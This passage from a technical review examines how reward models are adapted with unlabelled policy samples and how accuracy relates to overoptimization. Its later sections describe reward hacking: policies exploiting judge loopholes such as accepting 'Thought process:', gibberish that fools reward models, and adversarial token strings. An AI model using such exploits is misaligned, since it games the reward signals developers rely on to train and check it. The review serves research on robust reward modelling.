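The total is $0.7\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + 0.3\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ent}}$. No human preference pairs enter this training, whereas RLP, DIAL and MetaRM all keep them.

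Even so, the reward model became more accurate on labelled data. On 1,024 test pairs from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, the original model ranked 72.3% correctly. Adding the untrained attention module lowered accuracy to 68.3% with a Qwen policy and 69.2% with a Llama policy. After training, accuracy rose to 77.4% with Qwen and 78.6% with Llama. These are gains over the original model of 5.1 points (about 2.5 standard errors) and 6.3 points (about 3.5). But the test responses came from the dataset, so these figures don't measure accuracy on policy samples.

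A model can improve by learning from its own scores. If the highest-scoring of eight responses is usually better than the lowest, most of the self-made labels are right, and the new module can learn from them what the better responses have in common in the policy's hidden states. Scattered mistakes would largely cancel out, but the module would learn mistakes that follow a pattern. Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to favour apologies, and a policy that learned to apologize constantly. Labels made by such a reward model would teach the new module to favour apologies too.

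### What the borrowed features add

The main evaluation was AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model judges answers to general requests. The results below are for a Llama policy with eight billion parameters, trained with RLOO. RLOO is a policy gradient method that compares each response's score with the average score of the others in its group. The length-controlled figures adjust for judges' preference for long answers.

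| Reward model | Win rate, length-controlled | Win rate, raw |
|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 22.9 | 22.6 |
| Original, frozen | 28.4 | 30.2 |
| Original features, head retrained on its own scores | 31.0 | 31.8 |
| R2M, never trained | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| R2M, noise in place of hidden states | 25.4 | 26.4 |
| R2M, entropy loss only | 31.5 | 35.7 |
| R2M, pair loss only | 32.3 | 36.2 |
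| R2M | 34.5 | 38.2 |

Without training, the policy's hidden states hurt performance about as much as random noise did. Some of R2M's gain came from self-training alone, since retraining just the head on the original features raised the length-controlled win rate by 2.6 points. Adding the hidden states raised it by another 3.5. By this comparison, the hidden states account for a little over half of R2M's gain on this metric and four-fifths of its gain in raw win rate.

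The run without the pair loss is harder to interpret because its 31.5% is only half a point above the head-only run, while its raw win rate is almost four points higher. The entropy loss can't replace outside labels either, since it also starts from the reward model's current scores. The results have no error bars for variation between training runs, so the order of the partial versions could easily change.

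On summarization, the borrowed features seem to have mattered more. A small Pythia policy won 75.3% of comparisons when trained with the frozen reward model and 81.6% when trained with R2M. Retraining only the head cut the win rate to 66.9%, so self-training without the new features made the reward model worse for training the policy.

These runs don't show that the features have to come from the current policy. Hidden states from a frozen copy of the starting policy would also give the reward model extra features for each response, as would the reward model's own hidden states at earlier tokens, which the reward head doesn't normally receive. Testing either alternative would separate the benefit of tracking the policy from the benefit of having more features, but the published ablations include neither.

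R2M's gains were also smaller when other researchers tested it. *The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it against a newer reference model and with a different judge. With GRPO and the same 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy that Huang and colleagues had used, R2M raised the length-controlled win rate from 16.3% to 17.5% but lowered the raw win rate from 24.4% to 21.1%. Both had risen by at least three points in the original experiments.

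### A wide gap can be the wrong way round

Suppose the reward model scores "Sydney" 0.1 higher than "Canberra" as the capital of Australia. This pair's term in MetaRM's difference loss is $\sigma(0.1) = 0.52$. A gap of one point would raise it to 0.73, whichever city scored higher. But putting Canberra ahead would first require closing the existing gap, which lowers $\mathcal{J}$, so the ascent step pushes Sydney further ahead. Because $\sigma(|z|)$ is steepest near zero, the push is strongest when the scores are almost tied, which is when the reward model's ranking is least reliable.

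Widening a score gap is harmful when the reward model scores the wrong response higher. For the policy that maximizes the usual KL-penalized objective, a gap of $g$ multiplies the odds between two responses by $e^{g/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, as in MetaRM's experiments, and a gap of 0.1, the policy would favour Sydney by about 7 to 1 if the reference model had no preference. Doubling the gap would raise this to about 55 to 1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving the KL penalty, so it lets the policy drift further without correcting any mistake. It doesn't affect best-of-n sampling, which depends only on the order of the scores.

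R2M's pair loss has the same weakness, because it widens any gap between the top and bottom responses. Standardizing the scores removes the size of the gaps before the entropy loss is computed, although Huang and colleagues say that this loss works by "enlarging reward gaps". Scores of 5.00 and 5.01 give the same result as scores of 0 and 10. With only two responses, the standardized scores are always 1 and −1 unless the original scores are exactly tied, so the entropy is 0.37 and its gradient is zero.

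With eight responses, the loss depends on the pattern of the scores:

| Pattern of the eight scores | Entropy |
|---|---|
| One high, seven tied below it | 1.06 |
| Four high, four low | 1.75 |
| Seven tied at the top, one low | 1.97 |

Minimizing the entropy favours scoring one response well above the other seven, whose scores end up close together. If four responses are correct and four are wrong, the loss favours scoring one correct response above the other three correct ones. This might still help reinforcement learning by concentrating the reward on the response most likely to be good, which could explain why the entropy loss did fairly well alone. But it doesn't preserve real differences in quality among the other responses.

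Huang and colleagues argue that the loss amplifies only "genuine quality differences", first because the gradient vanishes when all the scores are equal. That is true, but equally good responses rarely get exactly equal scores, and standardizing stretches even tiny accidental differences to full size. They also argue that random errors cancel out. If either of two equally good responses could get the top score, each will get it half the time, so the average push on the gap between them is zero. But each time, the loss favours whichever response happens to score higher, so the gap can grow every time even though the average push is zero.

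Wang and colleagues designed SAVE (Self-supervised reward model improvement via Value-Anchored On-policy Feedback) to avoid inventing differences between responses. It adds a second head that predicts the average score of the policy's responses to a prompt. Responses well above this average become positives, those well below become negatives, and a contrastive loss pushes the two groups apart. In one example, the correct answers "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography" scored 7.47 and 7.72, against a predicted average of 5.38. Pairing the highest with the lowest, as R2M does, would train the model to prefer one correct answer to the other, whereas SAVE counts both as positive. Across six reward model benchmarks, SAVE raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with another. Highest-against-lowest pairs, without R2M's borrowed features, left it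 at 76.0% and 76.1%. However, SAVE's labels also come from the reward model, so if the model scores a bad response well above the average, SAVE counts that response as positive and the contrastive loss reinforces the mistake.

Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can spread scores widely without ranking outputs accurately. Of four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest reward variance for every starting policy they tried, and it produced the largest increase in learned reward. But it was inaccurate, and the gold reward did not rise to match. In another experiment, they replaced existing preference pairs with pairs of policy samples labelled by the gold reward. As the share of these pairs rose from none to all, reward variance doubled from 0.31 to 0.63, and accuracy on policy samples rose from 59% to 66%. Spread and accuracy improved together here, but the policy samples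 were labelled.

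## Whether the reward models judge policy outputs more accurately

Razin and colleagues raised their reward model's accuracy on policy samples by seven points when they replaced existing preference pairs with labelled pairs of policy samples. If training on unlabelled samples recovered even a third of that gain, accuracy would rise by about two points. None of the papers on RLP, DIAL, REED, MetaRM and R2M reports the adapted reward model's accuracy on pairs from the current policy, so it is unknown whether these methods achieve this.

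### A direct test

An evaluator would sample pairs of responses from the current policy to several thousand held-out prompts, have a trusted judge label them, and run both the original and the adapted reward model on the same pairs. Responses become more alike late in reinforcement learning, as Huang and colleagues note, so pairs from a late policy may be harder to rank than pairs from an early one. Accuracy could therefore fall from one policy to the next because the pairs are harder, but this can't explain a difference between two reward models tested on the same pairs.

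The judge also has to be independent of the reward model's training. If the same language model labels both the training pairs and the test pairs, and it is biased toward long answers, a reward model that has learned this bias will look accurate. Answer keys and unit tests avoid this problem on tasks that have them.

It would help to save the policy at several points during training and group the pairs by the policy's KL divergence from the starting policy. If adaptation works by improving coverage, the benefit should be small near the start and grow as the policy drifts. A benefit of the same size at every distance would suggest that the extra training had improved the reward model in general. A comparison with a reward model retrained for just as long on the labelled pairs alone would test this more directly.

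Methods such as RLP, which adapt the reward model once and then train a new policy, need to be tested on pairs from both the policy that supplied the unlabelled samples and the new policy. The first test shows whether the reward model learned anything from the samples, and the second whether what it learned still helps it judge the new policy's outputs.

### How many pairs it takes

At 70% accuracy, 1,000 independent pairs give a standard error of 1.4 points, so a two-point gain would be hard to distinguish from noise. If each reward model has an accuracy of about $p$ and scores its own set of pairs, the number needed per model to detect a gain of $\delta$ is about

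$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \cdot 2p(1-p)}{\delta^2}$$

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real gain. With $p = 0.7$ and $\delta = 0.02$, this gives about 8,200 pairs per model.

Scoring the same pairs with both models is cheaper, because only the pairs on which one model is right and the other wrong carry information about the difference. Let $b$ be the share that only the adapted model ranks correctly and $c$ the share that only the original does. Then

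$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[(b+c) - (b-c)^2\big]}{(b-c)^2}$$

If adaptation corrects the reward model's judgment on 6% of the pairs and makes it wrong on another 4%, about 2,000 pairs are enough to detect the two-point gain. If it corrects 11% and makes 9% wrong, the gain is the same, but detecting it takes about 3,900 pairs. Each distance group needs its own pairs, so a study with four groups might need 8,000 to 16,000 labelled pairs, fewer than the 64,832 that Stiennon and colleagues released.

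Mistakes by the judge raise the cost further. If the judge is right with probability $q$, and its mistakes are unrelated to the reward model's, a true accuracy of $a$ shows up as

$$a_{\text{measured}} = aq + (1-a)(1-q)$$

The measured gain is therefore $2q-1$ times the true gain. With a judge that is right 90% of the time, a two-point gain looks like 1.6 points, and the number of pairs needed rises from 8,200 to about 13,800. Drawing many pairs from each prompt helps less than drawing the same number from different prompts, since a reward model that misjudges one pair will often misjudge others from that prompt for the same reason.

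### What the papers measured instead

For each paper, the table lists the data used to measure the reward model's accuracy and the main evidence offered in place of accuracy on current-policy pairs.

| Method | Unlabelled data | Objective | Accuracy measured on | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLP | Samples from the first policy | Multi-view bottleneck, or majority-vote labels | Nothing, for the retrained model | Win rates |
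| Goal-conditioned contrast | None; labelled solutions from another model | Match positions within good solutions | Solutions from the starting policy; fixed pairs | Policy's benchmark scores |
| POLAR | Text from 184 models | Tell policies apart | Fixed benchmark | Policy's benchmark scores |
| DIAL, fixed datasets | Responses from the target domain | Align features | Fixed target-domain tests | None; no policy trained |
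| DIAL, reinforcement learning | Current policy's responses | Align features | Nothing | Policy's true reward |
| GRM | None, or general text | Predict next tokens | Fixed test sets | Gold scores |
| GRAM | Preference pairs without labels | Write both responses | Fixed test sets | Win rates, gold scores |
| REED | Current policy's transitions | Predict next state | Nothing | Policy's true reward |
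| ACWM-RM | Real robot videos | Predict next frame's features | Generated and real videos | How well the generator follows commands |
| MetaRM | Fresh policy samples each round | Spread the scores | Held-out original pairs | Spread of scores, win rates |
| R2M | Current policy's responses and hidden states | Self-made labels, entropy | Fixed test pairs | Win rates |

Goal-conditioned contrast and ACWM-RM have the accuracy tests that come closest to using policy outputs, but neither method used unlabelled policy samples. Lang and colleagues tested the original reward model and other sources of synthetic labels on RLP's policy samples, but did not test the retrained reward model.

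DIAL offers the best evidence that a reward model can become more accurate on a new kind of text without labels for it. Wu and Choudhury tested transfer between languages on three sets of 1,000 pairs, each translated into three languages. Accuracy rose by an average of four points, which is more than three standard errors even if the translations add no independent evidence and the nine tests count as only 3,000 pairs. In one of the Korean tests, they also varied the mix of training data while keeping the total fixed. Accuracy peaked with about 40% unlabelled Korean text and 60% labelled English, so beyond that point adding Korean text helped less than keeping the labelled English it replaced. But the answers all came from Reddit users, and none had been optimized against the reward model.

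For two of the methods, measuring the reward model's accuracy on policy outputs would have taken almost no extra work. In DIAL's reinforcement learning experiment, a language model already marked each response right or wrong, so sampling several responses per prompt would have produced pairs of one right and one wrong response. REED's simulator could have labelled any number of clips.

MetaRM's accuracy test on dialogue uses 8,500 held-out pairs, enough to detect a two-point change. But the pairs come from the original preference data, so they can show only that adaptation did no harm on that data, which is what Dou and colleagues use them for.

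R2M's accuracy on fixed pairs rose by five or six points. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, which also supplied the training prompts. Huang and colleagues also trained a baseline reward model on UltraFeedback's labelled pairs for those prompts, but they don't give its accuracy. Its accuracy on the same 1,024 pairs would have shown how much of R2M's gain ordinary labelled training could match. With RLOO and the Llama policy, the baseline raised the length-controlled win rate from 28.4% to 30.5%, but on summarization a similar baseline lowered the win rate from 75.3% to 67.3%.

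The R2M paper reports scores for fresh policy samples during training, measured on 128 test prompts every five steps. The average score was higher with R2M than with the frozen reward model, which the paper interprets as a sign of "reasonable and well-calibrated reward signals". But the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't fix the absolute level of the scores, so a higher average doesn't show whether the better response in each pair scored higher.

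### Ranking responses from a single model

Outside this family of methods, *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence on how well ordinary reward models rank a single model's responses. Part of its benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses questions with checkable answers in general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four language models each wrote 32 responses per prompt, and a program marked them right or wrong. The researchers dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of the responses were correct, then drew five pairs from each remaining prompt, each with one right and one wrong answer from the same model.

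The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, ranked 69% of these pairs correctly on average, and most of the others scored between 60% and 64%. Accuracy differed widely between subjects. On coding, reward models scored from 44% to 74%, and two well-known ones did worse than guessing. On graduate-level science questions, none scored above 59%.

This is most of the direct test described above, and a developer could run it on a policy at any stage of training. The published version doesn't measure the effect of drift, because none of the four models had been trained against the reward models being tested. The results therefore show that same-model pairs are hard to rank, but not that they get harder to rank as a policy is trained against a particular reward model. Frick and colleagues argue that choosing among 32 responses moves the distribution about as far as PPO does. By the usual formula, $\log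 n - (n-1)/n$, best-of-32 corresponds to a KL divergence of about 2.5. It also selects only from what the original model already writes, whereas PPO can make once-rare responses common.

If the policy improves during training, prompts that it once got right half the time may become too easy and be filtered out, while harder ones take their place. Accuracy on the early and late policies would then be measured on different prompts, which is another reason to compare reward models within each group.

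In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) came closer to measuring drift. They trained reward models on UltraFeedback, then tested them on new responses to UltraFeedback prompts from two versions of Llama 3 8B, the standard instruction-tuned model and one that had been through several rounds of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. GPT-4 labelled the response pairs. Explicit reward models, which have a reward head, were more accurate than implicit ones on both sets.

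The study compares explicit and implicit reward models, but it reports these accuracies only in a graph. Its broader tests changed the prompts and responses together. The two kinds of model were about equally accurate on familiar data, but explicit models were more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data. Across the different shifts, the implicit models' accuracy was 3% lower on average and up to 7% lower. Both kinds lost accuracy on unfamiliar data, but the results are further evidence that a reward head on good features helps with new text.

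Adding an adapted reward model to this design would nearly complete the test, but two problems would still need fixing. The second version of Llama was not trained against any of the reward models in the study, so training could not have taught it to exploit their particular errors. The GPT-4 labels also followed the same procedure as UltraFeedback's original labels, so a reward model could score well by copying GPT-4's preferences.

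### Can a fixed benchmark stand in?

Most researchers use fixed pairs because they are convenient. Shang and colleagues point out that ranking accuracy needs only preference labels, not the true reward. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes accuracy on a fixed dataset as common practice, but notes that how well this accuracy predicts the trained policy's performance is an open question.

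Frick and colleagues tested this with nine reward models. Each one ranked 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers then used DPO to train a copy of Llama on each reward model's rankings. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between anonymous models' answers, cast 12,190 votes comparing the trained copies. A higher Arena score means a model won more of these votes, and each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way.

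| Reward model | Average accuracy on same-model pairs (%) | Arena score of the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 69 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 62 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 60 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 64 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B | 61 | 1189 |
| None (Llama 3.1 8B before DPO) | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 61 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56 | 1173 |
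| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 63 | 1173 |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 61 | 1172 |

Four of the nine reward models produced no improvement. The correlation between the two columns is about 0.6 across all nine, but it falls to about 0.3 without Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model. Reward models with an accuracy of 61% produced some policies above the starting score and some below it.

Accuracy on another part of PPE predicted the Arena scores better. This part has 16,038 pairs of answers from different models, with votes from Chatbot Arena users. Frick and colleagues report an overall correlation of 0.77 between their evaluations and the final scores. With only nine reward models, the 95% interval around that correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Frick and colleagues also searched many combinations of metric and subject for the best predictor, so the highest correlations are probably inflated.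 The votes and the final scores also come from the same website, so both may reflect its users' taste in style. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final scores for style, the correlation with accuracy on the votes fell slightly, while the correlation with accuracy on right and wrong answers did not change.

Scores on RewardBench, the older public benchmark, correlated negatively with the results. Frick and colleagues had picked reward models that already did well on RewardBench, which leaves little variation for its scores to explain. They also criticize earlier benchmarks for creating some of their bad answers by altering good answers or changing the prompt. A reward model can learn to detect these artificial errors without getting better at detecting a policy's own errors.

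Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2* from new prompts written by people. They report that reward models score about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark, and that the new scores correlate highly with downstream performance. Some of this drop may come from the format rather than from harder questions. The original uses pairs of responses, but most of the 1,865 cases in the new version have one good response and three bad ones (*Beyond Rubrics*, 2026). A reward model has to score the good response above all three. If it ranks each pair correctly 90% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of these cases right, a drop of 17 points from the format alone. Real mistakes tend to fall on the same prompts, which would make the drop smaller.

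The responses in RewardBench 2 come from several language models, so it still doesn't measure accuracy on a single policy as it changes during training. Its correlation with performance comes from comparing reward models that differ in size, training data and other ways. That correlation doesn't show whether a small change in one reward model's score after adaptation predicts a change in the policy. At seven billion parameters, POLAR's pre-training improved the trained policy without raising the reward model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark.

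## Whether better coverage makes a reward model harder to exploit

A policy might exploit an adapted reward model just as easily even if the model were two points more accurate on current policy samples, because errors at the top of the ranking can do great harm while barely changing average accuracy.

### A few errors at the top

Suppose 2% of a policy's responses are bad, and the reward model scores them above all the others but otherwise ranks responses correctly. It misranks a random pair only when exactly one of the two responses is bad, which happens $2 \times 0.02 \times 0.98 = 3.9\%$ of the time, so its accuracy is 96.1%. But best-of-256 picks a bad response whenever the 256 samples include at least one, which happens $1 - 0.98^{256} = 99.4\%$ of the time.

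| Share of bad, top-scoring responses | Pair accuracy | Best-of-256 picks a bad one |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| 1% | 98.0% | 92.4% |
| 0.27% | 99.5% | 50% |
| 0.02% | 99.96% | 5% |

Correcting half of these errors halves the number of misranked pairs, but best-of-256 still fails 92.4% of the time. Adaptation would have to correct 99% of the errors to bring the failure rate down to 5%.

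Low accuracy can be equally misleading. A reward model could rank the better half of the responses perfectly, score them all above the worse half, and guess within the worse half. Its accuracy would be only 87.5%, but best-of-256 would pick the best of the 256 samples practically every time.

A short derivation shows how quickly a guarantee based on average error wears out. Put the learned and gold rewards on the same scale, and let $\bar e$ be the average absolute difference between them over the policy's samples. Best-of-n makes any response at most $n$ times as likely as before, so the average error among the selected responses is at most $n\bar e$. It follows that

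$$\text{gold reward lost by selecting on the learned reward} \;\le\; 2n\bar e$$

If rewards run from zero to one and the average error is 0.01, the bound at $n = 256$ is 5.12, which is too large to guarantee anything. For large $n$, best-of-n has a KL divergence of about $\log n - 1$, so the factor $n$ in the bound grows exponentially with the divergence. Low error on a policy's current samples therefore gives a guarantee only for policies very close to that policy.

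### How far accuracy predicts policy quality

Accuracy is a good guide when the errors are random noise. Suppose the learned reward is the gold reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* writes the accuracy in this case as an integral and solves it numerically, but it has a closed form. If $a$ is the accuracy, and $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma_z^2$ are the variances of the gold reward and the noise, then the share of any gain in learned reward that is also a gain in gold reward is

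$$\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_z^2} = \sin^2\!\big(\pi(a - \tfrac12)\big)$$

At 75% accuracy, half the gain in learned reward is real. Razin and colleagues used labelled policy samples to raise accuracy from 58.7% to 66.0%, which under these assumptions would raise the real share from 7% to 23%. A modest improvement in accuracy could therefore matter a great deal. But in this model a higher learned reward always means a higher gold reward on average, so the model cannot explain why gold reward often falls as learned reward rises.

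*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* tested how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the result of optimizing a policy against it. The study trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset with different shares of the labels flipped. Each served as the gold reward for the other nine, which gave 90 combinations. The outcome was how much gold reward a policy gained when optimized for the learned reward, relative to a policy optimized directly for the gold reward. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this outcome under best-of-n and 0.61 under PPO, but some reward models of similar accuracy behaved very differently. With one choice of gold model, the gold reward hardly fell as optimization increased, while with another it fell for nearly every learned reward.

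Switching the accuracy test to samples from the policy's starting model did not consistently help. The correlation fell to 0.64 under best-of-n and rose to 0.65 under PPO. The quality of the test responses mattered more. For PPO, the most informative pairs were those whose better response ranked near the top of the gold ranking, presumably because PPO moves the policy towards such responses.

Shang and colleagues found weaker correlations when they trained four small language models against 13 public reward models. Their harm-weighted version of accuracy does not penalize a wrong ranking if every rejected response scores below the policy's average. Even with this measure, the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

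Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found that accuracy on RewardBench 2 strongly predicted best-of-n performance, but in reinforcement learning it also mattered whether the policy and the reward model came from the same model family. Accuracy seems most useful when the optimizer stays close to the responses used to measure it.

Razin and colleagues report the finding most favourable to coverage. Training on labelled policy samples lowered their reward model's accuracy on the existing pairs from 76.2% to 63.0%, but the reward models that tended to cause reward hacking were those that did well on existing pairs and poorly on policy samples. After one pass of reinforcement learning, accuracy on the existing pairs had a correlation of −0.51 with the gain in gold reward. An average of accuracy and reward variance had a correlation of 0.94 with that gain. These figures are rough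 because they come from a handful of reward models, including one whose scores the researchers had deliberately moved closer together.

### Curves of learned and gold reward

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) introduced the standard way to measure exploitation. Its GPT-3 models are long out of date, but later studies still use its design. A reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for human annotators and labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimized against each smaller model and tracked the rewards from both that model and the 6-billion-parameter one.

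With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. For best-of-n, the gold reward peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is back at its starting value at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and is back at the start at about 2.7 times the distance. The learned reward keeps climbing past both peaks. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then correctly predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

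"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links the two coefficients to different kinds of error. Noise in the reward model's features removes part of every gain, which lowers $\alpha$. Errors on responses unlike the training data grow as the policy drifts, and these mostly determine $\beta$, which better coverage is meant to reduce. In the paper's experiments, $\beta$ fell smoothly as the reward model grew. More labels also helped, though four passes over the same labels gave no higher gold reward than one. If that also holds for RLP and DIAL, which train repeatedly on the original pairs, the extra passes alone would not explain their gains.

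There was also weak evidence that ordinary held-out loss tracks robustness. Reward models with equal loss reached similar gold rewards under best-of-1,000 sampling, whether they were large and trained on few labels or small and trained on many. However, these models were all trained the same way, and adaptation changes the training, so the relationship may not hold for adapted models.

### Fresh labels compared with fresh samples

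Developers could also collect new labels and train a new reward model at regular points during reinforcement learning. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same and the distances add up, the fitted curve predicts that dividing a total distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds raises the final gold reward by $\beta d \log k$. Retraining does not reduce the losses that determine $\alpha$.

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four rounds of iterated RLHF with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, a seven-billion-parameter gold model labelled pairs of samples from the latest policy for 1,000 instructions. They trained a new reward model on the labels, then trained a new policy starting from the original fine-tuned model. The gap between learned and gold reward narrowed from round to round. The gains levelled off after three rounds, and some overoptimization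 remained after four.

One of their comparisons comes close to isolating coverage. In some runs, the reward model learned only from the newest 1,000 pairs, so it had no more labels than in the first round, but the labelled responses came from a policy that had already drifted. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. In the later rounds, it stayed positive. Using the labels from all rounds worked better still.

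These runs follow nearly the same schedule as RLP and support its assumption that the new policy will drift in a similar enough direction for the old samples to be useful. But every sample pair in these runs had a gold label, and RLP has no gold labels for its samples. Wolf and colleagues also tried continuing with the previous policy instead of starting again. Policies that had already overoptimized rarely recovered, even with a better reward model, which is a concern for methods such as DIAL and R2M that adapt the reward model mid-run.

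### What unlabelled samples can add

Training on unlabelled samples could help by adding distinctions that the features lack. Suppose a reward model learned from preference pairs to penalize arithmetic errors in ordinary sentences, and the policy has started putting its calculations in tables, where the features don't capture the errors. Training on these tables might produce features that capture arithmetic errors wherever they appear, and what the reward model learned from the existing labels would then apply to tables too.

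This depends on the new mistake being an old mistake in a new form. Suppose instead that the policy starts ending its answers with a personal anecdote, and no labelled pair contains one. Imagine two populations of users who agree on every labelled pair, but one likes the anecdotes and the other dislikes them. The labels and policy samples are the same for both populations, however many unlabelled anecdotes are added, so any training method produces the same reward model for both. On a pair that differs only in the anecdote, that reward model is right for one population and wrong for the other.

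Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit on how much gold reward a given number of labels can support. In their model, each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ labelled comparisons and a KL divergence of at most $K$, the average gain over the starting policy satisfies

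$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the chance that a given response is a possible answer to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes $\log(1+2pM)$, further optimization cannot raise the limit. More labels raise it slowly. If $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 takes the limit from 3.8 standard deviations to 5.2.

The experiments testing this pattern used reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, a 70-billion-parameter gold model, and best-of-n sampling with n up to 8,192. For the smallest reward model, the highest gold reward followed the square root of $\log M$ with an $R^2$ of 0.992. $\log M$ itself fitted almost as well, with an $R^2$ of 0.990, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula.

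Unlabelled samples don't help in this model. Each response's reward is independent of the others, so a response that appears in no comparison has an expected reward equal to the average. The independence assumption leaves out the tendency of similar responses to be similarly good, which feature learning is supposed to exploit. The closest equivalent in the formula is $p$, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of how well preference data generalize across prompts. If better features multiplied $p$ by ten, they would add about 2.3 to the divergence at which the limit levels off. By this analogy, good features have the same effect as a larger set of labels, with the same diminishing returns.

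### When the labels are wrong

The discussion so far assumes that the labels are correct and the reward model generalizes poorly from them. But annotators also make systematic mistakes, such as preferring a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments cannot show this second source of overoptimization, since their gold model's labels are correct by definition.

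Better coverage could even make such errors easier to exploit. Suppose the labels favour confident answers, and the policy starts quoting exact percentages, which sound confident. A reward model with poor coverage might not associate the percentages with confidence, so they would earn no extra reward. A reward model with better features might make that association and score the answers higher, as it was trained to do.

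Human evaluation may not reveal the problem either. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that developers usually judge a reward model by whether people approve of the policy it trains. Since the training labels also came from human approval, training and evaluation tend to fail together, so an answer that fooled the annotators will probably fool the evaluators too.

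### Which errors a policy finds

A reward model may have many exploitable errors that a particular policy never reaches. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language models that grade mathematics answers against a reference. Some of these judges accept absurd answers, such as a single opening brace or the words "Thought process:". The team predicted which of 14 such patterns a policy would exploit first by calculating each pattern's exposure:

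$$\text{exposure} = N \times (\text{how often the policy produces it}) \times (\text{how often the judge accepts it})$$

Exposure is the expected number of undeserved rewards per training step at the start of training, with $N = 256$ responses per step. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 of those runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only six.

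In four further runs, the judge accepted the winning pattern less often than its rival (61% versus 90% in two runs, and 69% versus 86% in the other two). The pattern won because the policy produced it 3.6 to 5.6 times as often as the rival.

The judges' accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, accuracy scored 0.379 at separating exploited patterns from the rest, while exposure scored 0.974. One judge with 97.9% accuracy was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the model it was built from, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in one.

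Unlabelled policy samples supply only one of the two rates in this formula, which is how often the policy produces each pattern. Someone still has to know that a pattern is wrong to measure how often the judge wrongly accepts it. A good reason to concentrate on policy samples is that they show where a check or a label would help most.

The study by Lyu and colleagues gives weaker support for adapting a reward model only once. In four runs, they blocked one pattern with a rule, and each time the policy then exploited another. Their exposure figures predicted only the first pattern to become common. As that pattern spread through the policy's outputs, another that the judge accepted more often sometimes replaced it. Adapting a reward model to the first batch of samples might not prepare it for the replacement.

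The experiment used artificial conditions. The researchers taught the policy all these patterns by fine-tuning, and without that fine-tuning it exploited none of them within 300 training steps. The policy also exploited them only on hard problems, where an undeserved reward is often the only reward in its group and so has a much larger effect on the policy.

Direct attacks find errors that ordinary policy samples would probably miss. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trains an attacking model by reinforcement learning, using only the target reward model's score, and finds high-scoring text that is not recognisable language. An ordinary policy rarely writes such text, so adapting the reward model to its samples would do little to correct these errors. The errors may also do little harm in normal training, because policy gradient hardly reinforces very improbable responses, but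 a stronger optimizer could still exploit them.

Other attacks target process reward models, which score each step of a solution. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) searched for short strings of tokens that raise the score when added to eight mathematics solutions, then tried them on eight solutions to new problems. For the model with the largest high-scoring region around the strings, the gains did not carry over to the new problems. With so few solutions, the result only suggests that an exploit can be specific to the examples used to find it.

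*Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models* (2026) repaired the reward models it had attacked. The repair made successful attacks rarer and less severe, and made the models better at ranking correct reasoning above corrupted reasoning. A new attack designed for the repaired models still produced some large undeserved gains, so testing only the old attacks would have made the repair look more complete than it was.

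### Exploited responses as outliers

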